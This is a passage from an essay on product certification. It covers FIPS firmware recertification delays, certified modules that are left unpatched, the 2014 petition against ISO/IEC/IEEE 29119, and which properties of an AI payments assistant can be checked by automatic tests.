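Yubico had corrected firmware ready on 30 April 2019, but the changed firmware had to be certified again. When Yubico published the advisory on 13 June, the old firmware had lost its certificate and the new firmware was still waiting for one, so customers who followed the rules strictly had no certified version to use. Yubico replaced the faulty keys anyway, which was the right decision for security.

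A certificate can remain active even when the certified version has a known flaw. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists a weakness in certified version 3.1.2, where the time taken to compute some digital signatures can reveal information about the key. OpenSSL fixed it in version 3.1.8, but in August 2026 the certificate for 3.1.2 was still active and due to run until March 2030. OpenSSL advises users not to make these signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. Buyers therefore have to look beyond the certificate's status to find known faults.

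Vendors may commonly leave certified code unchanged. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. Many of these certificates were fairly recent, so some modules may not have needed an update. But vendors do have an incentive not to update because, as Peter Hesse commented under the post, changing the code brings the cost and delay of another validation, while leaving a bug in place costs nothing. He also complained that the public list does not distinguish a module unchanged since 2019 from one with eleven patches. An AI register could easily show the date of the last update and any known faults that remain.

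Flaws can also lie outside the boundary of the certified module. In an earlier Unmitigated Risk post, *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, Hurst gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts up many devices and sometimes checks that their firmware is genuine. Researchers at Binarly, a security company Hurst advises, found flaws in how U-Boot reads firmware files before and during that check. The encryption was sound, but the flaws were in the code around it, which a FIPS certificate may not cover.

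### The petition against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

Software testers have argued about whether their work should be standardised at all, while security certifiers mostly argue about products. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 sets out processes and documents for testing any kind of software, and its first three parts came out in 2013. In August 2014 the International Society for Software Testing started a petition asking ISO to withdraw those parts and suspend work on the next two.

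Many of the critics belonged to the "context-driven" school, which holds that a good tester chooses methods to fit the project. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) describes the response from testers as largely negative, because they found the standard prescriptive and thought it excluded this approach. Their case had two main parts:

- *Paperwork.* DevelopSense, the consultancy of the tester Michael Bolton, argued that the standard encouraged pointless documents that protect the company rather than improve the tests.
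- *Consensus.* The petitioners said that professional testers had not agreed to the standard. In Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, Cem Kaner called imposing it on them "a political power play". DevelopSense worried that lawyers and auditors would later ask testers why they had ignored an internationally agreed standard, and wanted the opposition on record.

Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied in September 2014. To address who had written the standard, he listed the editors' employers, including a government department, a charity and several small or medium-sized consultancies. DevelopSense responded that the editor at the charity had only recently left a large testing consultancy, and that several others still worked for firms that sell testing services. In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*, Banks, a member of the British panel that follows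 the working group, said the objectors would achieve more through their national standards bodies.

The complaint about paperwork was somewhat overstated. The standard lets an organisation adapt the processes and claim "tailored" conformity, and its examples include short documents for teams that work in quick cycles. ISO/IEC also note that the standard supports unscripted testing. Still, a small team has to write down its plans and its reasons for any departures from the standard, which takes time away from testing.

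The argument about consensus is harder to settle. Professional Tester's *Book burners threaten old new testing standard* objected that nothing would be published if everyone had to agree. But ISO's rules give weight to sustained opposition from an important group, and the committee's leaders had to judge whether the petitioners were such a group. Banks's advice is reasonable, but committee work takes years, and a consultancy that sells training in the standard can justify the expense more easily than an independent tester.

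The petition failed. A new edition of the standard's first part came out in January 2022, and IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2022) lists it as active. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 relies on the standard's processes and documents, so an AI company that tests its product thoroughly in some other way could fail an audit against that specification. DevelopSense feared a similar outcome. A scheme owner can reduce this risk by requiring evidence about the finished system and accepting any adequate set of records.

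### Which AI properties have exact answers

The algorithm tests work because the server knows the right answer to every question. Some requirements for the payments assistant have that feature, but the ones that matter most to customers often do not:

| Requirement | Is there an exact answer? | Possible automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs the certified model | Yes | Compare the SHA-256 digest of the model file with the one on the certificate |
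| Payments over €500 need the customer's approval | Yes, if ordinary code enforces the limit | Generate thousands of payments and check which ones go through |
| The assistant quotes the correct fee | Yes for the amount, no for the wording | Invent accounts and transactions, calculate the fees and compare the amounts |
| The assistant does not reveal account numbers | Partly | Plant random numbers in its files and search its answers for them |
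| The assistant gives a worried customer sensible advice about debt | No | None that could replace human judgement |

The first test needs access to the provider's computers, since an outsider can't calculate the digest of a file they never see. The test for account numbers would miss any that the assistant spelled out in words. For fees, the assessor can automate the marking, but would probably have to accept a pass mark below 100%. An assistant that quoted 99% of fees correctly might be better than the bank's staff, even though software with that success rate at calculating SHA-256 digests would be useless.

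A clean result also means less for a language model than for a cryptographic algorithm. Each SHA-256 digest depends on the whole calculation, so most programming mistakes spoil nearly every answer and a few thousand questions will expose them. One exception is a fault that Nicky Mouha found in 2022 in a widely used version of a related algorithm, SHA-3. It appeared only with inputs of about four gigabytes or more, far longer than the usual test messages. Faults that appear only with certain inputs are much more common in language models. An assistant could quote every fee correctly in English but wrongly in Polish, and the assessor would not find out unless some of the generated questions were in Polish.

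Automatic tests could still speed up recertification after a repair. If a provider fixes a fault in the code that enforces the €500 limit, a server could rerun the payment tests that afternoon and update the certificate. Recertification would take longer if the provider replaced the language model, because people would have to judge the system's advice again.
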